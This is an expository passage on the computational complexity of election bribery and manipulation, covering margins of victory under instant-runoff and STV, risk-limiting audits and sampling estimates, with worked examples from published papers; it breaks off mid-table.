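In the main hardness proof, the difficulty lies in finding a rival who can win. The proof starts from an NP-complete problem: given clauses of three true-or-false variables each, set the variables so that no clause has three equal values. Each candidate represents one way of setting all the variables. Each clause has six voters, one for each acceptable setting of its three variables, and the briber can change these voters' preferences on every variable except those three. A rival can therefore win at most one vote per clause. The disfavoured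 candidate has one vote fewer than there are clauses, and the briber cannot change these votes. To win, a rival needs a vote from every clause, which is possible only if the rival's values satisfy every clause. In the constructive form, the rival is given, so the briber only needs to check whether that rival can get enough votes.

Dorn and colleagues examined 60 combinations of voting rule, permitted change and cost model with equally weighted voters. Destructive bribery is NP-complete in 28 of them. Earlier work on constructive bribery had found hardness only for sequential majority voting, which decides one issue at a time, and only when changing a voter's preferences costs the same however much they change.

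Destructive bribery is in P for all four voting rules studied when a changed vote costs one unit and can become any other vote. The destructive minimum uses this cost model, and none of the 28 hard cases does. Under plurality, any voter can switch to any combination at the same cost, so a combination with no votes has no advantage over one that already has some. With *n* voters, at most *n* combinations have votes, and it is enough to test those, plus one more in case everyone votes for the disfavoured candidate. Under sequential majority voting, an unwanted meal loses as soon as the majority rejects one of its dishes, so the briber only needs to find the cheapest dish to defeat. The hard cases arise when the briber may change only some preferences, or when the price depends on what changes. Several of them are no longer hard if all voters charge the same price.

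### Moving only the disfavoured candidate

In destructive shift bribery, the briber pays voters to move the disfavoured candidate *d* down and cannot otherwise reorder their rankings. *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski, 2016) introduced this version as a model of negative campaigning. Running a constructive method for every rival would not solve the destructive problem, because constructive shifts only move a favoured candidate up.

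The destructive version is nevertheless easier for some rules. The table also includes results from Maushagen, Neveling and colleagues (2018), in *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections*, who studied rules with several rounds:

| Rule | Destructive, any new vote, one unit each | Destructive shifts | Constructive shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-approval | in P | in P | in P |
| Borda | in P | in P | NP-hard |
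| Maximin | NP-complete | in P | NP-hard |
| Copeland | NP-complete | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Plurality with runoff | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Instant-runoff voting | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The first column is not directly comparable with the others because the prices of shifts can differ between voters. Also, Maushagen and colleagues eliminate all candidates tied for last at once, while Xia breaks such ties differently.

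Under Borda, when *d* moves down *i* places in a vote, *d* loses *i* points, and a rival *c* gains one point if *d* passes *c*. Sorting shifts by gain no longer works when prices vary, since two small shifts may achieve the same gain as one large shift at a lower total price. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski instead go through the voters one by one and keep a table of the lowest price for each possible total gain. The table stays small because a Borda lead cannot exceed the number of voters times *m* − 1.

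Maximin becomes easier because moving *d* leaves the order of the other candidates unchanged. Rival *c* can gain votes only against *d*, so the briber can no longer help *c* against the elements in the hardness proof. But the same restriction makes plurality with runoff harder. In the 100-voter example, the plan that changed the fewest votes moved votes from Left to Centre, and shifting Right cannot do that.

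Maushagen and colleagues' proof for instant-runoff voting shows how indirect a successful plan may have to be. It again uses exact cover, this time with every element in exactly three sets. The disfavoured candidate *d* starts with the most first places, but a candidate *w*, who has only 12, could beat *d* in the last round. Each element is a candidate with 7 first places, and each set is a candidate with 6. If all the sets go out in the first round, each passes two votes to each of its elements. Every element then has 13 votes, so *w*, with 12, goes out next.

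The briber can pay certain voters to move *d* from first to second place. Each shift gives one set a seventh first-place vote, so that set survives the first round and transfers no votes to its elements. If the surviving sets form an exact cover, every element receives votes from only two sets and has 11 in total. The elements are then eliminated before *w*, who goes on to beat *d*. If the briber can afford only as many shifts as an exact cover has sets, and no exact cover exists, at least one element reaches 13 votes and *w* is eliminated too early to beat *d*.

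### Several seats or several disfavoured candidates

The destructive form also becomes harder if getting one rival ahead of *d* is not enough. *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting* covers elections that fill several seats, in which the briber wants to keep a group of candidates out. Under approval voting, this problem is NP-hard even with one seat when the briber changes whole ballots. If the group contains everyone except *p*, keeping it out of the only seat means making *p* the sole winner, which is the constructive problem.

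More seats make the problem difficult even if there is only one disfavoured candidate. To keep *d* out of a five-seat committee, the briber needs five others to finish ahead, and each changed ballot may help some of them more than others. The problem is easy again if the briber pays for each approval added or each approval deleted. For example, if the briber can only add approvals, they can count how many each acceptable candidate needs to pass the strongest disfavoured one, then fill the seats with those who need the fewest.

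Kusek, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *Bribery Can Get Harder in Structured Multiwinner Approval Election*, studied committee elections in which the candidates stand in a line and every ballot must approve an unbroken stretch of them. They write that the destructive form is typically at least as easy as the constructive one but seemed more challenging here, an impression they call "mostly an intuitive feeling". The restriction complicates removing a candidate from a ballot, because if the ballot approves three neighbours, the briber cannot delete the middle one without also deleting at least one of the others.

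### When the margin is harder than destructive bribery

Reisch and colleagues built a voting rule from a cup and one candidate who always wins. Under this rule, destructive bribery is trivial but the margin of victory is hard to compute. This gap depends on defining the destructive goal as stopping *d* from being the sole winner. If *d* is the sole winner before any bribery, a bribery achieves that goal exactly when it changes the set of winners, so the destructive minimum equals the margin. The two can differ only if *d* is not already the sole winner, which is always the case under this rule.

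The gap disappears for this rule if the destructive goal is instead to remove *d* from the winners, because removing the cup's winner then requires making that candidate lose the cup, which is NP-complete. The rule also favours one candidate by name, and Reisch and colleagues leave open whether a rule that treats all candidates alike can have the same gap.

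## Margins in real elections: instant-runoff counts, audits and samples

Under instant-runoff voting, even deciding whether changing one vote can unseat the winner is NP-complete. Australia uses the rule to elect its lower house, Ireland its president and several American cities their mayors, and officials there sometimes need to know how close a result was. Computer scientists have nevertheless written programs that find the margin from the ballots, usually within seconds.

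### Why the last round can mislead

Many jurisdictions order a recount when the last-round margin is small. This margin is half the difference between the last two candidates' totals, rounded up, which is the number of votes that must change to at least tie the last round. The true margin is never larger, but it can be much smaller.

Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, use an example with 86 votes:

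| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A > C > B > D | 40 |
| B > C > A > D | 21 |
| C > A > B > D | 10 |
| C > A > D | 10 |
| D > B > C > A | 5 |

Ten voters leave B off their ballots, which many real elections allow. A ballot drops out of the count once every candidate on it has been eliminated.

D goes out first, and D's five votes pass to B. C goes out next, with 20 votes to B's 26, and C's votes all pass to A, who beats B by 60 to 26. The last-round margin is 17. But suppose three of D's five voters put C second instead of B, and everyone's first choice stays the same. After D goes out, B and C have 23 votes each. If B loses the tie, all of B's votes pass to C, who beats A by 46 to 40, so changing three votes is enough to make A lose.

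The margin is 3 if the briber decides ties, the convention in most work on instant-runoff margins. Alphabetical tie-breaking would keep B in, so the briber would have to change a fourth vote.

*Risk-limiting Audits and the Margin of Victory in Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) gives a 1,000-ballot example in which changing one vote changes the winner. Velma wins the original count, beating Ulric in the last round by 496 to 379. The two weakest candidates, Yolanda and Zoë, start with 126 and 125 votes. If one voter switches from Yolanda to Zoë, Yolanda goes out first instead of Zoë, and her votes keep Xavier in the race. Velma then no longer receives Xavier's votes, so she goes out before the last round and Ulric wins.

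In the Australian seat of Balmain in 2011, the Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the last round, so the last-round margin was 1,239 votes changed. But the Greens had been only 775 votes ahead of Labor one round earlier, and Blom and colleagues point out that 388 changes could have eliminated them at that stage.

### Bounds from the round totals

The totals for each round already say something about the margin. Cary (2011), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory for Instant-Runoff Voting*, illustrates this with five candidates:

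| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynda | 107 | 112 | 114 | 186 |
| Diana | 130 | 133 | 134 | 146 |
| Charlene | 35 | 46 | 84 | – |
| Barney | 40 | 41 | – | – |
| Adrian | 20 | – | – | – |

Wynda wins the last round by 40 votes, so 20 changes would tie it. In round 3 she is only 30 votes ahead of Charlene, who is last, and 15 changes would make them level. The margin is therefore at most 15. (Cary counts a changed ballot as one removed and one added, so his figures are twice as large.)

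Wynda still wins if every elimination stays the same, so the closest elimination gives a lower bound on the margin. In round 2, Barney is five votes behind Charlene, and three changes would reverse their order. That order doesn't matter, because together they have 87 votes, fewer than Wynda or Diana, so both will be eliminated before either of those two. If we treat them as a single elimination, the gap to Wynda is 25 votes. The closest elimination is then in round 1, where Adrian is 15 votes behind Charlene. Reversing that takes at least eight changes, so the margin is between 8 and 15.

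These bounds take almost no time to compute, but with 13 candidates the upper bound can be 1,024 times the lower one. Cary shows that no method based only on the totals can do better in the worst case, because elections with identical totals in every round can have very different margins. The totals do not show where each ballot would go next if a different candidate were eliminated.

### Searching the elimination orders

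Magrino and colleagues' exact algorithm uses the ballots themselves. It considers the possible orders of elimination and asks how many changes each would take. For one complete order, a linear program gives the answer. Let *N*(*R*) be the number of ballots with ranking *R*, *q*(*R*) the number changed into *R*, and *m*(*R*) the number changed from *R* into something else. The program is:

- make the sum of all *q*(*R*) as small as possible;
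- the new number of ballots with ranking *R* is *N*(*R*) + *q*(*R*) − *m*(*R*), which must be at least 0;
- *m*(*R*) is at most *N*(*R*), and the sum of all *q*(*R*) equals the sum of all *m*(*R*);
- in each round, the candidate due to go out has no more votes than any other remaining candidate.

The last condition is linear only because the elimination order is fixed. That order determines which candidates remain in each round, and so which candidate each ranking counts for.

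With four candidates, 18 elimination orders end in a new winner. With 18 candidates there are more than 6 × 10¹⁵, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them in groups. A group consists of all orders with the same ending, such as "A finishes second and C wins". To find a lower bound on the changes a group needs, the algorithm deletes every candidate outside the ending from all ballots and solves the linear program for the rest. Any set of changes that produces a complete order also produces its ending on these shortened ballots, so no order in the group can need fewer changes than the bound.

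The branch-and-bound search keeps track of the smallest margin found so far for a complete elimination order, starting with the last-round margin. It repeatedly takes the group with the lowest bound and splits it by adding one more candidate to the front of the ending. If a group's bound is not below the smallest margin found so far, the algorithm discards the group.

The search starts slowly because the first bounds are useless. If the ending specifies only that D wins, deleting everyone else leaves D unopposed, and the bound is 0. The main contribution of Blom and colleagues is a second bound that works well at this stage and needs only simple counting. For D to win the 86-vote election, A must be eliminated while D is still in the race. At that point A has at least 40 votes from first choices alone, while D has at most 5, because only five ballots rank D above A. Each change narrows the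 gap of 35 by at most two, so at least 18 changes are necessary. This is more than the last-round margin of 17, so the search can discard all six orders in which D wins.

The same reasoning, with one linear program at the end, settles the whole election:

| Ending | Number of orders | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| D wins | 6 | at least 18 |
| B wins | 6 | at least 7 |
| C wins, D second | 2 | at least 18 |
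| C wins, B second | 2 | at least 10 |
| C wins, A second, D third | 1 | at least 8 |
| C wins, A second, B third | 1 | exactly 3 |

Once the search has found the elimination order that needs three changes, no other order can need fewer. On another election with four candidates, the original algorithm solved 20 linear programs and the improved one solved four.

### How the algorithms performed

Blom and colleagues ran both algorithms on 29 American elections from 2007 to 2014 and on all 93 seats in the 2015 New South Wales lower-house election. The results include:

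| Election | Candidates | Margin | Last-round margin | Original algorithm | Improved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 1,111 | 3,650 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 11 | 35 | 162 | 65 seconds | 1 second |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 1,013 | 1,013 | 91 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 50,837 | 50,837 | over 72 hours | 1.3 seconds |
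| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 6,949 | 6,949 | over 72 hours | 1.2 seconds |
| Lismore, New South Wales, 2015 | 6 | 209 | 1,173 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Murray, New South Wales, 2015 | 8 | 8,574 | 8,574 | 354 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The improved algorithm never took much more than five seconds. The Minneapolis election had 36 candidates, but the algorithm had to solve only two linear programs, presumably because most candidates were so weak that simple counting ruled them out. The NP-completeness proof depends on elections with many candidates and carefully arranged preferences, a combination not found in these elections.

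Blom and colleagues also tried both algorithms on 261 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, with a limit of 30 minutes per set. These data were harder, and the improved algorithm failed on 10 sets and the original on 30. In seven of its ten failures, the improved algorithm still narrowed the margin to a range of at most nine votes.

In 115 of the 122 public elections, the margin equalled the last-round margin. Sarwate and colleagues saw the same pattern in their overlapping collection and suggest that most of these elections had at most two viable candidates, who met in the last round. In all but one of their elections, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, the instant-runoff winner was also a Condorcet winner.

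Sarwate and colleagues also tested bounds that are quick to compute, including a lower bound based on the same idea as Cary's. The lower bound was exact in 18 of 31 elections with known margins. In the rest it was too low by about 0.3% to 9.5% of all votes cast, counting each changed ballot once. The worst case was a 2010 Oakland council race in which two candidates in the middle of the field were 131 votes apart. They had too many votes to be grouped together, so the lower bound was 66, while the margin was 2,329. The upper bound was usually within a vote or two of the true margin, but in Aspen it was 162 when the margin was 35. The lower bound there was 4.

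With small adjustments, the exact algorithm can also compute how many ballots someone would have to add or remove to change the winner. This helps when ballots go missing or people vote twice. In Lismore, changing 209 ballots could have altered the result, but adding ballots would have taken 417. If officials had lost 300 ballots there, they could have been sure that the loss did not change the winner.

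### Parliaments and elections with several seats

In *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017) combine the margins of individual seats, each decided by its own instant-runoff election, to assess how many votes would have to change to alter the outcome for a whole parliament. For example, if losing four seats would end a party's majority, the smallest number of vote changes that could do this is the sum of the four smallest margins among the seats it holds.

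Margins are much harder to compute when one election fills several seats by the single transferable vote. A candidate then wins a seat by reaching a quota, and votes above the quota pass on at reduced value. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017), in *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections*, give an example with 60 voters, two seats and a quota of 21:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
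| A > C | 6 |
| B > C | 4 |
| B > C > D | 6 |
| C > D | 9 |
| D > A > B | 15 |

A has 26 votes and takes the first seat with a surplus of five. Only six of A's ballots name another candidate, so each of these passes to C with a value of 5/6. C now has 14 votes, B has 10 and D has 15. B is eliminated and all ten of B's votes pass to C, who takes the second seat with 24. As with tied winners, the margin refers to the whole set of winners.

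With *n* candidates and *k* seats, there are *n*! possible sequences and "*n* choose *k*" possible sets of winners. Blom and colleagues multiply the two to describe the search space, which gives 144 combinations here and about 435 million for ten candidates and three seats. The reduced values also turn the linear program into a much harder non-linear one. If one more voter chose A > C, A's surplus would be six and seven ballots would share it, so each would be worth 6/7. The briber's changes therefore affect both how many ballots C receives and how much each is worth, and the program has to multiply these two unknowns.

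The 2017 algorithm could find exact margins only in some small elections. For larger ones, a simplified version computes lower bounds. In *Advances in STV Margin Computation*, Blom, Ek and colleagues (2026) substantially improved a later lower-bound algorithm and obtained higher bounds for real elections.

A good lower bound on the margin can be enough in practice. In 2013, officials recounting Western Australia's Senate election, which filled six seats, found that 1,375 ballots were missing. The result did not stand, and the state voted again in 2014. If someone had shown that changing any of the six winners would take at least 1,376 extra ballots, the missing ballots would have been no reason to doubt the result.

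### Why audits need the margin

After an election, officials may check a random sample of paper ballots against the electronic records. In a risk-limiting audit, the chance of confirming a wrong result is below a fixed limit, such as 5%. If the sample does not provide enough evidence, officials draw more ballots or count them all by hand.

Some checks of paper ballots can miss a wrong winner. For its instant-runoff elections, San Francisco tallied ballots from randomly chosen precincts and compared the number of first, second and third choices for each candidate. It also ran an instant-runoff count within each sampled precinct. The city's task force found two sets of ballots that give identical results under this procedure but elect different candidates.

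One of the methods that Sarwate and colleagues propose uses the margin directly. If the margin of the recorded votes is *M*, the result can be wrong only if at least *M* records are wrong. A randomly drawn ballot then has a chance of at least *M*/*n* of exposing an error. The chance that *K* ballots, drawn with replacement, all match their records is at most

(1 − *M*/*n*)^*K*

For the 2010 Oakland mayoral election, with a margin of 1,013 among 122,268 ballots, 361 matching ballots bring this below 5%.

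An audit that uses the wrong margin may check far more ballots than it needs to, or too few to detect a wrong result. Aspen's 2009 council election had 2,544 ballots and a margin of 35 when counted as an instant-runoff election. With that margin, 217 matching ballots would be enough to end the audit. An auditor who knew only the lower bound of 4 would need 1,904, which is safe but hardly better than a full count. An auditor who relied on the last-round margin of 162 would stop after 46 ballots and have about a 53% chance of missing all 35 wrong records.

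This method treats every mismatch as if it had helped the reported winner, although many errors are harmless. The alternative is to audit each elimination separately, but this can require a very large sample when minor candidates have similar vote totals. In Oakland, one early elimination was decided by 83 votes. Eliminating the seven weakest candidates as a group raises the smallest gap to 2,025 votes.

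### Estimating the margin from a sample

Pollsters never see all the votes, so they cannot run any of these algorithms. Dey and Narahari (2018), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, show how to estimate the margin from randomly drawn votes. Their guarantee has three parameters. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimate differs from the true margin *M* by at most

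*cM* + *εn*

The first term allows an error in proportion to the margin, and the second an error in proportion to the number of voters. The sample sizes depend on the rule:

| Rule | *c* | Votes to sample |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-approval | 0 | (12/*ε*²) ln(2*k*/*δ*) |
| Approval voting | 0 | (12/*ε*²) ln(2*m*/*δ*) |
| Borda and other scoring rules, Bucklin | 1/3 | (12/*ε*²) ln(2*m*/*δ*) |
| Maximin | 1/3 | (24/*ε*²) ln(2*m*/*δ*) |
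| Copeland | close to 1 for large *m* | (96/*ε*²) ln(2*m*/*δ*) |

For plurality, an error of at most 10% of the electorate with 99% confidence takes about 6,360 votes. (Dey and Narahari say 3,600, but by their own formula that number gives only 90% confidence.)

The formulas do not include the number of voters because the permitted error is a percentage of it. An error of ten per cent is 1,000 votes in a town of 10,000 voters and 100,000 in a city of a million. A random sample estimates shares of the vote, and its accuracy depends on the size of the sample, not the population. If the permitted error were a fixed number of votes, the sample would have to grow with the electorate.

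An error of 10% is too large for most purposes, since a plurality margin cannot be much more than half of the votes. Reducing the error to 1% requires a sample a hundred times as large, or about 636,000 votes. Even a sample of that size would not distinguish the Oakland mayoral race, which had a margin of 0.8%, from a tie. Sampling can tell a landslide from a competitive race, but it cannot measure the margin of a very close one. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors will be smaller, but Dey and Narahari also prove that the sample needed by any method grows in proportion to 1/*ε*².

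For Borda, the estimate uses the gap between the two highest scores. Let *g* be this gap divided by the points for first place. Changing one vote closes the gap by at most twice the points for first place, so the margin is at least *g*/2. Changing a vote that ranks the winner above the runner-up can always close the gap by at least the points for first place, so the margin is at most *g* + 1. An estimate of 2*g*/3 is therefore off by no more than about a third of the margin, which explains the value of *c*.

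The method also runs in polynomial time for maximin and Copeland, even though computing their exact margins is NP-hard. The Copeland result is weaker than it seems, because with many candidates the permitted error is almost as large as the margin. The results do not cover instant-runoff voting.

### How close a losing candidate came

The margin of victory applies to the winner. The corresponding number for a losing candidate is the constructive minimum, the smallest number of votes that must change to make that candidate win. In 2017 Faliszewski, Piotr Skowron and Nimrod Talmon proposed judging how well a candidate did by how much bribery it would take to make that candidate win.

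A candidate who places lower can need fewer vote changes to win. In the 86-vote election, B is the runner-up and C comes third, yet C needs three changes to win and B needs 17. B's most likely opponents in the last round are A and C, and 60 of the 86 ballots favour either of them over B. The search through elimination orders can compute these numbers if it keeps only the orders in which the chosen candidate wins.

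*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applies this idea to New York City's 2021 primaries and Alaska's 2024 elections, and lists a margin for every candidate who could have won within a set allowance of votes. It also compares the winners' margins with those from before the two places adopted instant-runoff voting. The average fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York and by 11.4 in Alaska. Some of that fall may come from how the margins were measured, because the earlier figures are the first candidate's lead over the second, while an algorithm computes the later ones. The candidates also changed between the elections, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall is due to the voting rule.

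## Bribery compared with manipulation by voters

In manipulation, a given group of voters chooses its own votes while all other votes stay fixed, whereas a briber must also choose whose votes to change. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore describe bribery as manipulation in which the manipulators are not fixed in advance. A briber can often achieve more with the same number of votes but has more possibilities to search through, so it is not obvious which problem is harder.

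### Adding votes, changing votes and willing voters

For manipulation, the coalition minimum is the smallest number of manipulators who can make a candidate win, or stop a candidate from winning, by adding their votes to a fixed set of other votes. Xia studies it alongside OPT-BRIBERY and calls it "unweighted coalitional optimization".

The smallest willing coalition is the smallest group of existing voters who all prefer another candidate to the current winner and can make that candidate win by changing their own votes. This definition assumes that the votes already cast are sincere. The coalition's size is never smaller than the margin of victory, which is the same minimum without the condition on preferences.

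In the 29-vote election, ten voters rank A > B > C, fifteen rank B > A > C and four rank C > A > B. The numbers compare as follows:

| | A wins: votes changed | A wins: votes added | C wins: votes changed | C wins: votes added | Smallest willing coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | none exists |
| Instant-runoff voting | 1 | 1 | 11 | 22 | none exists |
| Borda | 1 | 1 | 11 | 22 | 1 |

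Under plurality, each new vote for A narrows B's five-vote lead by only one, so A needs five new votes to tie with B and win the tie-break. C needs 12, because 11 would leave B and C tied at 15 votes each, and B would win the tie-break.

Twenty-five voters rank C below both rivals, so under instant-runoff voting C's opponent in the last round has 25 votes. C starts with four votes and needs 22 added votes to win. Changing a vote also takes one from the opponent, so 11 changes are enough.

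Under Borda, 22 new votes bring C to 52 points. If half of them rank A second and half rank B second, A finishes with 50 and B with 51, so C wins. With 21 new votes, C would have 50 points and A and B would have 100 between them, so at least one of them would have 50 or more and beat C, either outright or on the tie-break.

No willing coalition can defeat B under plurality or instant-runoff voting, because 15 of the 29 voters like B best. They would not help to defeat B, and their votes alone are enough for B to win. Under Borda, one A > B > C voter can move B to last place. This lowers B's score from 40 points to 39, and A wins the resulting tie.

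In the table, a candidate never needs more changed votes than added ones. For stopping a current winner *d*, Xia proved that this always holds under instant-runoff voting and maximin. To prove it for instant-runoff voting, suppose that adding *k* particular ballots would unseat *d*. Replacing the votes of *k* voters who rank *d* first with those ballots gives the same election as adding them, except that *k* ballots for *d* are missing. While *d* is in the race, every rival has the same total as in the election with added ballots and *d* has *k* fewer, so *d* is eliminated no later. If fewer than *k* voters rank *d* first, changing all their votes leaves *d* with no first-place votes, and *d* cannot win.

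Xia's bound is weaker for Copeland's rule and ranked pairs, where the margin is at most the destructive coalition minimum times a factor of order log *m*. A new ballot with *c* at the top helps *c* in every pairwise contest, but a changed ballot helps *c* only against candidates the voter had ranked above *c*, so it may take several changes to match one new vote.

### How much a willing voter can do

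A voter who already prefers the challenger can change the scores less than a voter whom a briber chooses freely. Suppose *a* is winning under Borda with *m* candidates, *b* is second, and a voter prefers *b* to *a*. This voter helps *b* most by moving *b* to first place and *a* to last. If *b* is in place *i* and *a* is directly below, *b* gains *i* − 1 points and *a* loses *m* − *i* − 1, which closes the gap by *m* − 2. If there are other candidates between *b* and *a*, the gap closes by less. A briber can pick a voter who ranks *a* first and *b* last, and swapping the two closes the gap by 2(*m* − 1).

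With three candidates, a willing voter can close the gap by at most one point, while a bribed voter can close it by up to four. If *b* is 1,000 points behind, *b* needs at least 1,000 willing voters to catch up, but about 250 well-chosen bribes may be enough.

Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, show that if every ranking is equally likely, the smallest willing coalition differs from a simple estimate of this kind by at most a constant, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. For Borda the estimate is the gap between the top two candidates divided by *m* − 2. For plurality it is the gap itself, because a willing voter can only switch from a third candidate to the runner-up. The full problem has an unknown for every type of voter who might join and every ballot they might cast, but Pritchard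 and Wilson reduce it to a linear program with two unknowns. They find that the coalition only needs to be able to bring *b* level with *a* and to bring *b* up to the average score of all the candidates.

The condition about the average can be impossible to meet under veto. Suppose 20 voters give ten last places each to B and C and none to A, so that A wins. Voters who prefer B to A never rank B last, so they cannot reduce B's ten last places. They can move last places from C to A, but A and C will still have only ten between them, so one of them will have at most five. B therefore cannot win, and by the same reasoning neither can C. A briber, however, could make B win by paying some of the voters who rank B last.

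In *Frugal Bribery in Voting*, Dey, Misra and Narahari (2015) study a briber who may approach only "vulnerable" voters, those who prefer the briber's candidate to the current winner. A small party with few campaigners might concentrate on these voters because they are easy to persuade. If persuading them costs nothing, the briber may as well approach them all, and the problem becomes ordinary manipulation by a known group. For 3-approval, this version is in P, although unrestricted bribery is NP-complete.

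If each vulnerable voter has a price and the briber has a budget, the briber must again choose which voters to bribe. Dey and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for *k*-approval when *k* is at least 5, even if every price is either 1 or infinite. For Borda, it is NP-complete even if every vulnerable voter charges 1 and the budget is 2, where the problem is to decide whether bribing two vulnerable voters can make a given candidate win.

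### Turning one problem into the other

If the number of bribes has a fixed limit *k*, a method for manipulation also solves bribery. One can take every set of *k* voters, treat its members as manipulators and ask whether they can elect the favoured candidate. Bribery can succeed if the answer is yes for at least one set. With 29 voters and *k* = 3, there are 3,654 sets to try. (In the 29-vote election only ten of them are really different, because the voters cast just three different rankings.)

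If the method for manipulation is fast and *k* is fixed, this takes polynomial time. Faliszewski and colleagues use this to turn Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's fast methods for one manipulator into fast methods for one bribe under plurality, Borda and many other rules. The approach fails if *k* is part of the input, because there can then be too many sets to try.

The opposite translation, from manipulation to bribery, uses prices to restrict the briber to the manipulators' ballots. Each manipulator gets a placeholder ballot and a price of 0, every other voter gets a price of 1, and the budget is 0. The briber can then change only the manipulators' ballots, but in any way, so bribery succeeds exactly when manipulation does. Priced bribery is therefore at least as hard as manipulation under every voting rule. The same construction works when votes have different weights.

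Without prices, neither problem is always at least as hard as the other. Under approval voting, manipulators do best by approving only their favourite, so a single count shows whether they can succeed. Bribery, however, is NP-complete because the briber also has to choose which ballots to replace. The same contrast exists under Schulze's rule. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) gives a polynomial-time method for any number of manipulators, whereas Reisch and colleagues proved that the margin of victory is hard to compute.

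The effect of choosing voters is clearest under maximin and Copeland's rule. Manipulators who want to stop *d* can pick a rival *c* and all rank *c* first and *d* last, so trying each rival gives the destructive coalition minimum quickly. Under maximin, each new ballot adds one to the rival's score and nothing to *d*'s, so if *d* leads the strongest rival by *g* points, exactly *g* manipulators can produce a tie. A briber must also choose which voters to bribe, and that choice alone makes the margin NP-complete to compute.

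To show that manipulation can also be the harder problem, Faliszewski and colleagues constructed an artificial rule for elections with three voters. Each ranking encodes a string of zeros and ones. If the string starts with 1, the rest is a puzzle, and if it starts with 0, the rest is a proposed solution. The puzzles come from an NP-complete problem, such as partition. All the candidates win in two cases:

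- all three ballots are puzzles, or all three are solutions;
- exactly one ballot is a puzzle, and at least one of the other two solves it.

Otherwise nobody wins. A briber never needs to change more than one ballot. If the three ballots are not all of the same kind, one differs from the other two, and the briber can replace it with one that matches them.

Suppose the two fixed ballots are a puzzle and a wrong solution, and a single manipulator casts the third. If the manipulator submits another puzzle, there are two puzzles and one solution, and nobody wins. The manipulator can succeed only by submitting a correct solution, so manipulation is NP-complete. The briber doesn't have to solve the puzzle because, unlike the manipulator, the briber can remove it from the election.

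### From one manipulator to a margin of one

Hardness results for manipulation can help prove hardness results for bribery, although the two problems can differ. Bartholdi and Orlin proved that planning a single strategic vote is hard under instant-runoff voting. Xia used their theorem to prove that deciding whether the margin of victory is 1 under this rule is NP-complete, confirming a conjecture by Magrino and colleagues.

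The following small election illustrates the construction. A manipulator wants *c* to win, and ten other people have already voted:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| *a* > *c* > *b* | 3 |
| *b* > *a* > *c* | 3 |
| *c* > *a* > *b* | 4 |

If the manipulator ranks *c* first, *a* and *b* tie for last place with three votes each. Alphabetical tie-breaking eliminates *b*, whose votes pass to *a*, and *a* beats *c* by 6 to 5. The manipulator can elect *c* only by ranking *b* first. If the manipulator votes *b* > *c* > *a*, *a* is eliminated first, all of *a*'s votes pass to *c*, and *c* beats *b* by 7 to 4.

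To turn this into a question about a margin, add a candidate *d* directly below *c* on each of the ten ballots, and add 11 voters who rank *d* first. There are now 21 voters, and *d* wins with a majority of one. If one of *d*'s supporters switches to the manipulator's successful ballot, with *d* added at the bottom, the count goes like this:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
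| Round 2 | – | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Round 3 | – | – | 11 | 10 |

The other three candidates are eliminated in the same order as before, while *d* stays in with ten votes. In the last round, every ballot that does not rank *d* first counts for *c*, so *c* wins and the margin is 1.

No other kind of change can defeat *d*. The changed ballot must come from one of *d*'s supporters, since *d* otherwise keeps a majority. If *c* is eliminated before the last round, the ballots that originally ranked *c* first pass to *d*, their second choice, and *d* regains a majority. For example, if the changed ballot ranks *c* first, *b* is eliminated, then *c*, and *d* beats *a* by 14 to 7. So *c* must reach the last round, which requires a ballot that would also have elected *c* in the original election.

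The construction works for any number of candidates, as long as at least one of the fixed ballots ranks *c* first. Manipulation is still NP-complete under this restriction. A fast test for whether the margin is 1 would therefore also give a fast way to plan a manipulator's vote. Xia's proof for ranked pairs uses the same approach but adds two candidates.

### Manipulation and margins under different rules

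Rivest and colleagues put results on manipulation and on margins next to each other in 2011. The following table combines most of their comparison with the results for Schulze's rule:

| Rule | One manipulator elects a favourite | A coalition elects a favourite | Margin of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with runoff | in P | in P | in P |
| Borda | in P | NP-complete | in P |
| Schulze | in P | in P | NP-complete |
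| Copeland, maximin | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The columns differ partly because manipulators want to elect a particular candidate, while the margin is the number of votes that must change to unseat the winner. This difference in goals is the main reason Borda is easier in the last column, as electing a favourite by bribery is NP-complete under Borda too.

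Researchers did not settle how hard it is to manipulate Borda until 2011. In *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) prove that the problem is NP-complete even with two manipulators. Their proof uses a puzzle in which one is given *q* numbers that add up to *q*(*q* + 1) and must decide whether the numbers 1 to *q* can be written in each of two rows, in any order, so that each column adds up to its given number.

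For 3, 4, 6 and 7 the answer is yes:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
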